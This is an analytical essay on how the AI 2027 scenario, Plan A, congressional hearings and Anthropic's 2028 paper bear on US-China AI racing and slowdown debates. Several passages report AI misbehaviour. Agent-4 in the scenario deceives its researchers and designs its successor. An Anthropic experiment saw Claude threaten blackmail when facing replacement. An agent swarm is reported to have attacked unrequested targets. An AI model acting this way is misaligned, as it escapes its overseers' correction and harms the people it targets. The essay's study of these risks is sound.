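The committee has the same evidence in both endings and doesn't know whether Agent-4 is misaligned, but the narrator tells readers that it is. A reader who finds the misalignment far-fetched can still believe in the spies, the chip shortage and the two-month gap, and is left with a story about a close contest in which America would be foolish to stop.

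A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that Agent-4 is misaligned with probability *m*, that a slowdown would give researchers a probability *f* of fixing it, and that slowing down carries a probability *c* of losing to China. Treat losing to China as being as bad as extinction, which is generous to the supporters of racing. Then:

chance of a good outcome from racing = 1 − *m*

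chance of a good outcome from slowing = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *m* + *m* × *f*)

Suppose *f* is 50%. A committee member who thinks there is a 50% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned should vote to slow down unless the chance of losing to China is more than about 33%. A member who puts the risk of misalignment at 10% should vote to race if the chance of losing to China is more than about 5%. These invented numbers illustrate how two people could agree on everything AI 2027 says about China and still vote differently.

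The race ending does little to settle the argument between readers who see a warning and readers who see a call to race. It vividly shows what happens if Agent-4 is misaligned, but a story cannot show how likely that is. The AI Futures Project tried to assess the likelihood in separate research papers on AI goals, which a busy official is less likely to read.

### Appendix M

The AI Futures Project expected some readers to mistake the slowdown ending for its policy. Appendix M, "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", explains that the ending is a guess at the most likely way for people to stay in control, starting from the situation in October 2027. By then the United States has a misaligned AI and a close Chinese rival, and very few people hold a great deal of power. The project would not recommend getting into that situation.

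In Appendix M, Kokotajlo and his colleagues also say that they prefer choosing to slow down over choosing to race, but that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". They promise policy recommendations that will be "quite different" from anything in the story. A reader can therefore cite them in favour of the committee's vote to slow down, but not in favour of the merger or the plan to crush China.

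Appendix W repeats the disclaimer and adds that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It describes the ending as a way to "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work, and virtuous people winning power struggles. It links to a passage in *Situational Awareness* that uses the same phrase for the default plan. The AI Futures Project thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something similar, and that many people at the leading companies do not expect to need a slowdown at all.

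These disclaimers are clear but easy to miss. On the website, Appendix M is a box that readers have to open, just before they choose between a red ending and a green one. The colours mark the green ending as the better one, but readers can't tell from them that it contains decisions its writers reject, such as the president's choice to race in February 2028. Because the president rejects a compromise and a golden age follows, that choice looks like a good one.

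Alexander is blunter about the better outcome in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*. He writes that if alignment succeeds, power will by default go to a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch, in a system that "could still fairly be described as technofeudalism". Appendix V leaves open whether such a committee would ever give up power. In the slowdown ending, both Americans and Chinese depend on the goodwill of a committee they did not elect.

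### "Why America Wins"

Many readers complained that the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replied that America's advantage in computing power would decide the contest. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But America's chips were spread over many companies, and even Google had only about 15% of the world total. If China put 10% of the world total into one national project while the leading American company had 15–20%, China could stay within three to six months of that company.

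The post gives talent much less weight. In the scenario's model, multiplying the supply of top researchers by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times faster, because they wait for computing power to test their ideas. Kokotajlo's team concludes that two to four times as many talented people would barely help China. This may underestimate the benefit. If the benefit of extra talent tails off smoothly, as a power law, the same figures imply that four times the talent would make research almost twice as fast. That could offset much of a two-to-one disadvantage in chips, at least until AI systems did most of the research.

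The post's policy advice could have come from a China hawk. It says that for people interested mainly in the arms race, nothing is more important than enforcing the chip controls. Weak enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. It argues that a government that understood the stakes would put enforcement above even national defence, and that a few hundred million dollars might be enough to "decisively win the AI race".

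In the same passage, the AI Futures Project says it worries most about misalignment and would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on a framework for developing AI responsibly. It tells the administration to use friendly relations with China to negotiate a treaty or, if the administration prefers to "play hardball", to do so properly.

Someone can consistently want a treaty and still tell people who reject one how to compete. Chip controls could help with both, by giving America time to be careful and China a reason to negotiate. But the advice leaves out the main lesson of the race ending. The post says better enforcement could decide between "total American domination of the future" and total Chinese domination, which is true only if the winner can control its AI. In the race ending, America has the chips and the lead but loses control of its AI, so neither country dominates.

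The post's forecast could also encourage haste. The AI Futures Project expects China to be in a strong position if AGI arrives in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, because China already has plentiful energy and will by then have more of its own chips. An official who believed this and doubted that Washington would enforce the controls might decide to build superintelligence quickly, while America was still ahead.

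### The recommendations arrive

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the policies it had promised in another long scenario, *AI 2040*. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries make their AI research public and advance slowly together. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo stressed in an interview with Lawfare that Plan A, unlike *AI 2027*, is a recommendation.

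Plan A describes the agreement missing from AI 2027 and shows how little its authors liked either of the earlier endings. They now summarise AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". They also write that whoever wins the race will probably not have much of a lead, and they do not expect the winner to slow down alone for safety, which is what the committee does in the slowdown ending.

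## How security readers received AI 2027

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, but security specialists have said little about the scenario by name. Lawfare, which had published Kannegieter's attack on Aschenbrenner, was among the first to respond. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from twelve days after the release, the law scholar Kevin Frazier took listeners through the plot and discussed both endings with two of its writers. He liked that it made people name concrete steps instead of trading guesses about the probability of doom. His praise is a reason to read AI 2027 but doesn't favour any of the four policies.

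The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, called the scenario "a timeline we need to take seriously" in *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*. The group found the scenario convincing on how a small advantage could become an insurmountable lead within months, a view that supporters of racing share. Vice President JD Vance, the most senior official known to have read AI 2027, was unsure whether America could pause, because China might not pause.

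Officials and analysts have discussed the same subjects far more often without mentioning AI 2027. Their statements are good evidence of what its security readers already believed, but do little to show that it changed anyone's mind.

### The June 2025 hearing

Twelve weeks after AI 2027 came out, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing at which Beall described two races with China. Nobody in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), mentions AI 2027 or either of its endings.

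Some of the discussion resembled the plot of AI 2027, in which Agent-4 designs Agent-5 after researchers have caught signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors, and called this a "very clear red line". Jack Clark, head of policy at Anthropic, said that if an AI occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it "to design its own successor".

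But the speakers had other sources for these fears. Clark was describing an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a job at an invented company and emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark also had his own company's forecast that very powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Beall had co-founded Gladstone AI, the firm behind *America's Superintelligence Project*. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the subject of rogue AI with a clip from *The Matrix*.

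The speakers disagreed about how much loss of control should affect policy towards China:

| Speaker | On losing control of AI | On China |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Mahnken, defence analyst | Worried that America would worry too much | Build faster and slow China down; an agreement is far off |
| Mark Beall, former Pentagon official | Wanted a classified programme to measure the risk | Build faster, tighten controls, and talk if uncontrollable AI seems close |
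| Jack Clark, Anthropic | Wanted the government to test models | Tighten chip controls and build power plants |
| Rep. Ritchie Torres | Did not raise it | Pursue dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project |
| Rep. Seth Moulton | Wanted limits on the most dangerous uses | Win the race, and seek something like a Geneva Convention |
| Rep. Jill Tokuda | Asked whether any country, including America, might lose control | Proposed no policy |

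Tokuda's question came closest to the race ending of AI 2027. She asked whether a country's failure could produce an independent AI that everyone else would have to deal with, even if America had its own systems in order. She ran out of time and asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

Of the witnesses, Beall took loss of control most seriously, but he was more cautious in his spoken testimony than in his written statement. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. When he spoke, he left out both points and suggested "a narrow dialogue" about guardrails. He may have been short of time, but he was also addressing a committee that Congress had set up to compete with China, at a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". He coupled his suggestion of dialogue with a promise that America would outcompete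 Beijing.

Clark (2025) called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because America also had to get safety right. Before the committee he added that Americans could manage the risk of misbehaving AI at home but "we can't manage this in China". In AI 2027's slowdown ending, too, the American AI ends up safe and the Chinese one does not. Someone who believes this can support racing because they fear loss of control. In their view, every month of American delay makes it more likely that the first superintelligence will be a badly tested Chinese one.

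Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether safety and speed conflict. Clark thought they did not, and compared AI to cars, which sell better with seat belts and airbags. Mahnken said that too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow America down. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. But Andrew Yao, one of China's most honoured computer scientists, had been warning about them publicly. In AI 2027, warnings from Chinese safety researchers help persuade the General Secretary to seek a treaty. An official who shared Mahnken's suspicion would find that hard to believe.

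*Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The post agrees that this was progress but says there was still far too much obsession with beating China.

### Readers who expect China to cheat

Dave Kasten, who follows AI policy in Washington, says outsiders underestimate how widely people there distrust Beijing. By his account, people in Washington assume that China is "a by-default faithless negotiating partner" and will want a war with America in 2027 or later. Kasten stressed that he was reporting this view and did not share it. Others in the same online discussion questioned the part about war. China's leaders have reportedly told the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but a deadline for readiness does not establish whether they plan to invade.

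Kasten's remark is one observer's impression, and it was about attitudes to China in general, not about AI 2027. But Aschenbrenner's expectation that treaties will fail fits it. Mahnken thought an agreement was far off for a different reason, telling Moulton that nobody yet knew how AI would develop. The scenario's date would also have caught the attention of anyone already worried about Taiwan in 2027.

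A reader with these beliefs can finish the race ending and still want the United States to race. When China asks for arms control in August 2027, this reader sees the losing side playing for time. Beijing's "unprecedented concessions" in November look like proof that pressure works. To this reader, the theft of Agent-2 confirms that China cheats, and the only treaties in either ending are frauds. The reader may accept that Agent-4 is dangerous but conclude that an American pause would only let China build something just as dangerous first.

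The effect is easy to put into numbers. Take the committee member who gives even odds that Agent-4 is misaligned, and who can accept up to about a 33% chance of losing to China before racing looks better. If both countries slow down under an agreement, the chance of losing is the chance that China cheats multiplied by the chance that cheating wins:

| | Cheating wins half the time | Cheating wins one time in ten |
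|---|---|---|
| 90% chance that China cheats | 45% chance of losing | 9% |
| 20% chance that China cheats | 10% | 2% |

These figures are invented, but they show how two people can agree completely about Agent-4 and still vote differently because of what they think about China. Racing is the better choice only if China will probably cheat and the agreement lets it gain by cheating. Nobody is likely to persuade a distrustful official that Beijing has become trustworthy, but it might be possible to design an agreement under which cheating seldom works. The AI Futures Project eventually tried to design one.

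### What Kokotajlo told interviewers

On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo mentioned that both endings of AI 2027 have a deal between the United States and China instead of a war. AI systems design both deals and use them to betray people. His main point was that the outcome is very good or very bad for most people depending on who, if anyone, controls the AI.

A month later Kokotajlo gave a strong case for racing. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him what fears would drive the arms race. Kokotajlo described two countries that both have superintelligence, one that keeps it locked up and another that lets it redesign its factories and armed forces. After about a year, he said, the second country would completely dominate the first. It might have fleets of stealth drones that could destroy the American air force,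 and perhaps lasers that could shoot down nuclear missiles. He thought that dismissing this threat to nuclear deterrence was "sticking your head in the sand".

Kokotajlo then added that AI 2027 is "a forecast, but it's not a recommendation", and that such a race would be very bad for humanity. A security official could easily accept the forecast and ignore the disclaimer, because Kokotajlo had explained in detail why a country that held back would be defenceless and had offered it no other way to defend itself. Someone advising a president would find it hard to tell his explanation of why presidents would probably race from advice to do so.

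Later in the conversation, he added that developers cannot reliably distinguish an AI that shares their goals from one that pretends to, so a country that uses its superintelligence aggressively may be arming a system it does not control. In Douthat's summary, Washington and Beijing would each believe that their AI was working to increase their own country's power, and one or both would be wrong.

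The AI Futures Project added a note to the AI 2027 website on 22 November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the team said that none of them knows exactly when AGI will arrive and that 2027 was only the most likely single year when they published. Kokotajlo had already told Douthat in May that he was leaning towards 2028. The note answers readers who took the title as a firm prediction and might dismiss the whole scenario if 2027 passed quietly. It does not correct those who took the story as an argument for beating China, because their reasoning applies equally to 2028 or 2032.

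By August 2026 Kokotajlo had answered them more directly, saying in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that slowing American progress would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on it. One rule he suggested would require companies to use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

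This policy would avoid the problem of trust, because America could start without a promise from China. It is a little hard to reconcile with AI 2027, where DeepCent carries on during OpenBrain's slowdown and catches up within two months. The two are compatible if China finds it easy to catch up with America but much harder to overtake it. America would then lose its lead without China gaining one, and someone who believes that a lead of months decides everything would still reject the policy.

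### Plan A and the problem of trust

Plan A, the agreement at the centre of *AI 2040*, comes in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Project compares it with four other ways America might respond to superintelligence, called Plans B, C, D and S. It argues that most policy proposals turn out not to work when somebody tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed, and it presents *AI 2040* as that test of its own proposal. The AI Futures Project expressed limited confidence in the plan, announcing *AI 2040* under the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of".

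The plan assumes that the two governments do not trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The steps are:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because very few companies can design or make them.
2. They establish where all the existing chips are.
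3. They move the old and new chips into secure data centres that both sides can inspect.

Companies would also have to publish their AI research, so that each government could see what the other's companies were doing.

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to punish a country that cheats anyway, with each side able to shut down or destroy the other's AI chips. Under the arrangement described in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted messages to continue. Chinese data centres would go to Canada. In terms of the table above, Plan A is meant to ensure that cheating rarely wins, even if China is 90% likely to cheat.

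It therefore takes seriously the objection Kasten describes, which neither ending of AI 2027 did. A distrustful American still has a second objection. Astral Codex Ten argues that China should welcome the deal because it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. An American who thinks the United States is winning will conclude that a tie would leave it worse off. The AI Futures Project replies that the winner will probably not have much of a lead and will probably lose control of its AI. But someone who does not believe in misalignment has little reason to trade a lead for a tie, however good the inspections are.

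In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the plan by comparing it with nuclear deterrence. He points out that deterrence is stable because some weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike, so neither side has to fire first. Data centres within a rival's reach would not survive, so in a crisis or a false alarm each government might hurry to destroy the other's chips before losing its own. He also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though either country might refuse. He still thinks cooperation is possible, since large data centres and chip factories are fairly easy to observe.

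Forethought, a research organisation, worries that if the deal collapsed, the intelligence explosion it had postponed might come much faster than it would have without a deal. How much this matters depends on how dangerous an ordinary race already is. If an ordinary race carries a 99% risk of extinction, a faster explosion can add at most one percentage point. If the risk is 10%, a collapse could add up to 90 points. Security officials who think the risk of misalignment is low therefore have a reason to fear Plan A that its authors hardly need to consider.

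*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* found another gap in Plan A. The plan describes in detail how the two governments would watch each other's chips and threaten to destroy them, but it barely covers how they would jointly decide how fast to proceed and when an AI was safe enough. A deadlock over either question could break the agreement even if neither side cheated.

These critics write mostly for people already interested in AI. Security journals were discussing the same problems that summer, though not necessarily in response to *AI 2040*. Six weeks after *AI 2040* came out, War on the Rocks published *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws warnings for AI from the history of arms control. It begins in early 1963, when the dispute between Washington and Moscow over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. They never agreed on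 a number, and that summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal, because those were the hardest to detect from abroad. Plan A would need far more intrusive inspections than the ones negotiators failed to agree on in 1963.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) opens with the 18 days in June 2026 when the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide. Rasser wants officials to have options between inaction and a complete stop. The committee in AI 2027 also lacks such options, since it votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 and considers little in between. The June shutdown makes it harder to argue that Washington would never interrupt a leading American AI while China was racing, though taking a product away from customers is easier than giving up months of research.

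Plan A and the China hawks' agenda already overlap on chip tracking. At the June 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location so that smugglers could not send them to China. Kokotajlo lists chip tracking among the steps he would like to see soon, because an agreement would depend on knowing where the chips are. If Congress passed the bill to beat China, it would also put in place part of what a truce would require.

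### What think tanks accept and dispute

The assumption that AGI deserves serious planning has gained ground. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND runs, in which participants work through an AGI crisis in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), published in Foreign Affairs, recalled how the attacks of 11 September and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset presidents' plans, although officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind such events. This argument for preparing does not depend on AGI arriving in 2027 or on any other date.

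The Center for a New American Security now treats AGI as a question of national power. Its *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. The framework allows that a country could build AGI and end up weaker, as America does in AI 2027's race ending. But its subject is still the balance between the two governments, whereas in AI 2027 the decisive loss of power is to AI systems.

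Analysts disagree more about whether there is one race. RAND (2026) describes a "pentathlon" of five, including developing AGI, using AI in the armed forces and adopting it across the economy. It also says that damaging AI accidents may become a persistent problem, so that a country's gains would depend partly on how well it copes with them. Neither ending of AI 2027 fits this picture, because the danger comes from a single hidden failure in one leading system, which a country could not recover from even if it handled small accidents well.

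AI 2027's picture of China has been contradicted most directly, though by people who were not replying to it. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and said they want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar case. In the scenario, China gathers its best people and most of its new chips into one project. Chan described an industry of separate companies, many of them short of chips and money, that give their models away to win users. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

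Chan's evidence does not rule out AI 2027's account of China. Beijing could change its mind, as it does in the scenario, and some Chinese companies say they want AGI. He also described a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but for making chips. He thinks American export controls helped cause it. The controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may strengthen the Chinese chip industry later. He calls them a partial solution and would put most of the effort into American AI.

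Chan agrees with Kokotajlo's team on one point. He said America would have "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, but he doubts that China has entered that race. If he is right, the American lead in AGI is safer than the race argument suggests, and America would lose less by pausing. Chan instead concluded that America should compete harder in the areas China cares about.

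Chinese theft of American AI, which the scenario describes in its chapter on Agent-2, was also the subject of an April hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Witnesses there worried about a slower form of theft that is easier to deny. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited reports by Google and Anthropic on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Chan said that Chinese laboratories had done this through networks of disguised accounts. He added that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese researchers were also making real advances of their own. That weakens Kokotajlo's claim that slowing America would slow China, because only the part of Chinese progress that depends on American models would stop.

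Representative André Carson opened his remarks at the hearing by saying that if American models stayed ahead, Americans could decide "the rules of the road", including protections for workers and civil rights. Like Aschenbrenner, he wanted a lead because it would leave room for rules. But the rules he listed concerned jobs, electricity bills and discrimination, and none addressed the possibility that nobody would control the winning AI.

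Experts also dispute what AGI would do to the balance of power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence or mainly put destructive weapons within reach of many more people. Kokotajlo told Douthat that superintelligence could probably overturn deterrence. If the spread of weapons is the larger danger, beating China would not remove it, and the American and Chinese governments would have a shared threat to discuss. The collection also examines whether the race is more dangerous than the uncertain period before AGI, when neither side can tell how close the other is.

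By September 2026 Brookings was publicly asking the committee's question from AI 2027. In its podcast episode *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, Chan and Elham Tabassi discussed runaway AI, regulation and the rivalry with China. The episode also covered whether existential fears were overshadowing more immediate threats, a doubt that would lead some listeners to reject the scenario's priorities even if they accepted its dates.

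## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028: the branching format used as advocacy

AI 2027 warns readers that neither of its endings is a recommendation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, also describes two scenarios, but it asks American policymakers to bring about the first, in which the United States and its allies are far ahead of China in AI in 2028. In the second, China has almost drawn level. Anthropic published the paper while President Trump was visiting China, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted.

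### The two branches

Both branches start from Anthropic's estimate that the best American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic thought Chinese companies had stayed that close by obtaining American chips, which they smuggled in or used remotely in data centres abroad, and by distilling American models. The branches differ in whether Washington stops both practices.

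If it does, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a large advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Washington has enough leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on trade and AI governance.

If Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the chip rules, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028. China uses its slightly weaker models more widely in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI across poorer countries, and Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure. Anthropic's introduction describes Chinese firms as "even overtaking America" in this branch, but they never overtake it in the scenario itself.

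Anthropic urges three policies:

1. Close the gaps in the chip controls, with more money for enforcement and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment.
2. Act against distillation, for instance by making clear in law that it is illegal and by helping American companies share information about it.
3. Promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use of chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out.

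Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the two-scenario format in a post from January 2025, three months before AI 2027. In the passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he wrote that the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, if China could not get millions of chips. In the other scenario, a "bipolar" world, China's industrial base might help it take a commanding lead. Chhabra (2025) gave a Senate committee the same message on Anthropic's behalf that December, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

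### How large the chip advantage is

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's output would therefore go from 25 times Huawei's to 50 times, not counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. That ratio is presumably lower because Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

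More computing power lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to turn into a growing advantage in everything else.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* shows how much policy could change these ratios. It cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued as before. If Washington let Nvidia sell China the chips then under discussion, the advantage would shrink to about 2 to 1. The post estimates that the main AI safety bills would raise the cost of training a model by 1–2%, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times. Someone who cares mainly about the lead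 should therefore worry far more about chip sales than about safety rules.

### How the branches differ from AI 2027's

| | AI 2027 | Anthropic's *2028* |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at the branch | Whether to keep using an AI that may be misaligned | Whether to cut China off from American chips and models |
| Who decides | Ten officials and company leaders, in October 2027 | Congress and the administration, in 2026 |
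| Main danger | An AI with goals of its own, American or Chinese | The Chinese Communist Party with powerful AI |
| Better ending | People survive, under a small American-led group | Democracies lead by 12 to 24 months and set the rules |
| Do the writers recommend it? | No | Yes |

No AI escapes control in either of Anthropic's branches. The company works on that risk and has often written about it, but here it appears only as something that careless competition makes worse. In AI 2027's race ending, America leads throughout and everyone still dies. A two-year lead would have saved them only if the committee had used it to investigate Agent-4.

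AI 2027 leaves readers to decide what policy follows from its story. Anthropic's scenarios leave them less to work out, because the second describes what happens if policymakers ignore the company's recommendations.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, called this a false dichotomy in the ChinAI piece *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He shares the concern about surveillance, but thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He wanted to see several other scenarios that he thought were more likely than Anthropic's two. Anthropic could, for example, have described a scenario in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway with its own chips, an American company is two years ahead and loses control of its AI, or the two governments reach an agreement.

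### Holding China back and racing it

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It prefers to call it a continuing contest, although a few paragraphs later it describes the contest as "in large part a race for compute". It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead.

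Slowing a rival does differ from speeding up, because it leaves more time for safety research. Suppose that China is six months behind, that both countries advance at the same pace, and that America wants to be 18 months ahead in two years' time. It could get that lead by halving China's pace or by raising its own by half. But if America speeds up, it gets through two years' worth of progress in 16 months, which leaves eight fewer months for safety research than slowing China would.

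That is a reason to prefer chip controls to a crash programme. But none of Anthropic's three policies would have made American companies slow their race with each other, and selling American AI around the world would bring in money to build more of it. The paper says that a long lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules, but it does not propose using any of the lead to delay a dangerous model, which was Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a lead.

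Anthropic's evidence on safety mostly concerns China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When a US government centre used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to fear a Chinese model at the frontier, but they do not show that American companies become more careful as their lead over China grows, since each still has American competitors. Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and cites a mathematical model of AI races in which extra competitors sometimes reduce the danger.

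### Reactions and the company's interest

The paper drew little public comment from security analysts. Two weeks after it came out, Ding wrote that he had expected more debate. He pointed out that many people qualified to criticise it worked for Anthropic or hoped to, including former Biden officials who had shaped AI policy. That may explain some of the silence, though he offered no evidence that anyone had held back for this reason.

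Ding's own criticisms are about timing and use. Amodei had earlier predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and Ding joked that AGI had been two years away ever since he started working on the subject in 2017. He disputed Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and its main effects were on communications, transport and logistics. He also did not accept that China would be better at putting AI to use, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

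The joke is less convincing now, given how quickly AI advanced in the following months. The point about armies is stronger, because an army still has to buy equipment and retrain soldiers however capable the model is. If Ding is right about that, a Chinese model a few months behind, or even a few months ahead, is much less dangerous than Anthropic suggests.

Nvidia does not seem to have answered the paper, but its position was already known. According to Astral Codex Ten, which is very critical of the company, Nvidia argues that the chips it wants to sell China are second-rate and would not affect the balance. Other supporters of exports say that selling chips to China discourages it from learning to make its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling. It adds that executives at leading Chinese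 laboratories blame the controls for their shortage of chips. If Chan is right that the controls work now but may backfire later, the two sides are partly describing different periods.

All three of Anthropic's policies would also help its business. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, a law against distillation protects its product, and export promotion finds it customers. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) describes distillation as a commercial worry that Amodei presents as a national security threat. It can be both, because a Chinese company that copies Claude cheaply takes revenue from Anthropic and shortens the American lead. The overlap does not make the advice wrong, but it is a reason for officials to get their figures on distillation from a source with no commercial stake in it.

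### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) made an argument that the May paper had left out, that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

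His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to what they could verify.

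In the second step, as Shultz quotes the essay, any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If Americans slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei therefore wanted America to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on distillation, and improve security at the AI companies.

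The size of the lead then determines how much safety work the plan allows. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, a commenter replying to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) calculated the gap from an index of model capability. A Chinese model released on 23 October matched a score that an American model had first passed on 23 April. That six-month gap is a quarter to a half of the time Amodei wanted. The 12 to 24 months in the May paper would match it exactly, so the controls are supposed to provide the time that the slowdown would use.

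Critics attacked the plan from both sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump, who opposed slowing down. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to slow the country down.

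At the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies had not agreed on what counts as slowing down or who would check it, and that Trump had shown no interest. Singer thought China's refusal probably reflected the state of relations with Washington and could change once Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

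American policy was mixed. Three days before Amodei's essay, Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. Yet Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that by early October Washington was planning to offer Beijing an emergency notification system for AI. Such a system is much easier to agree on than a limit because it does not require either country to slow down.

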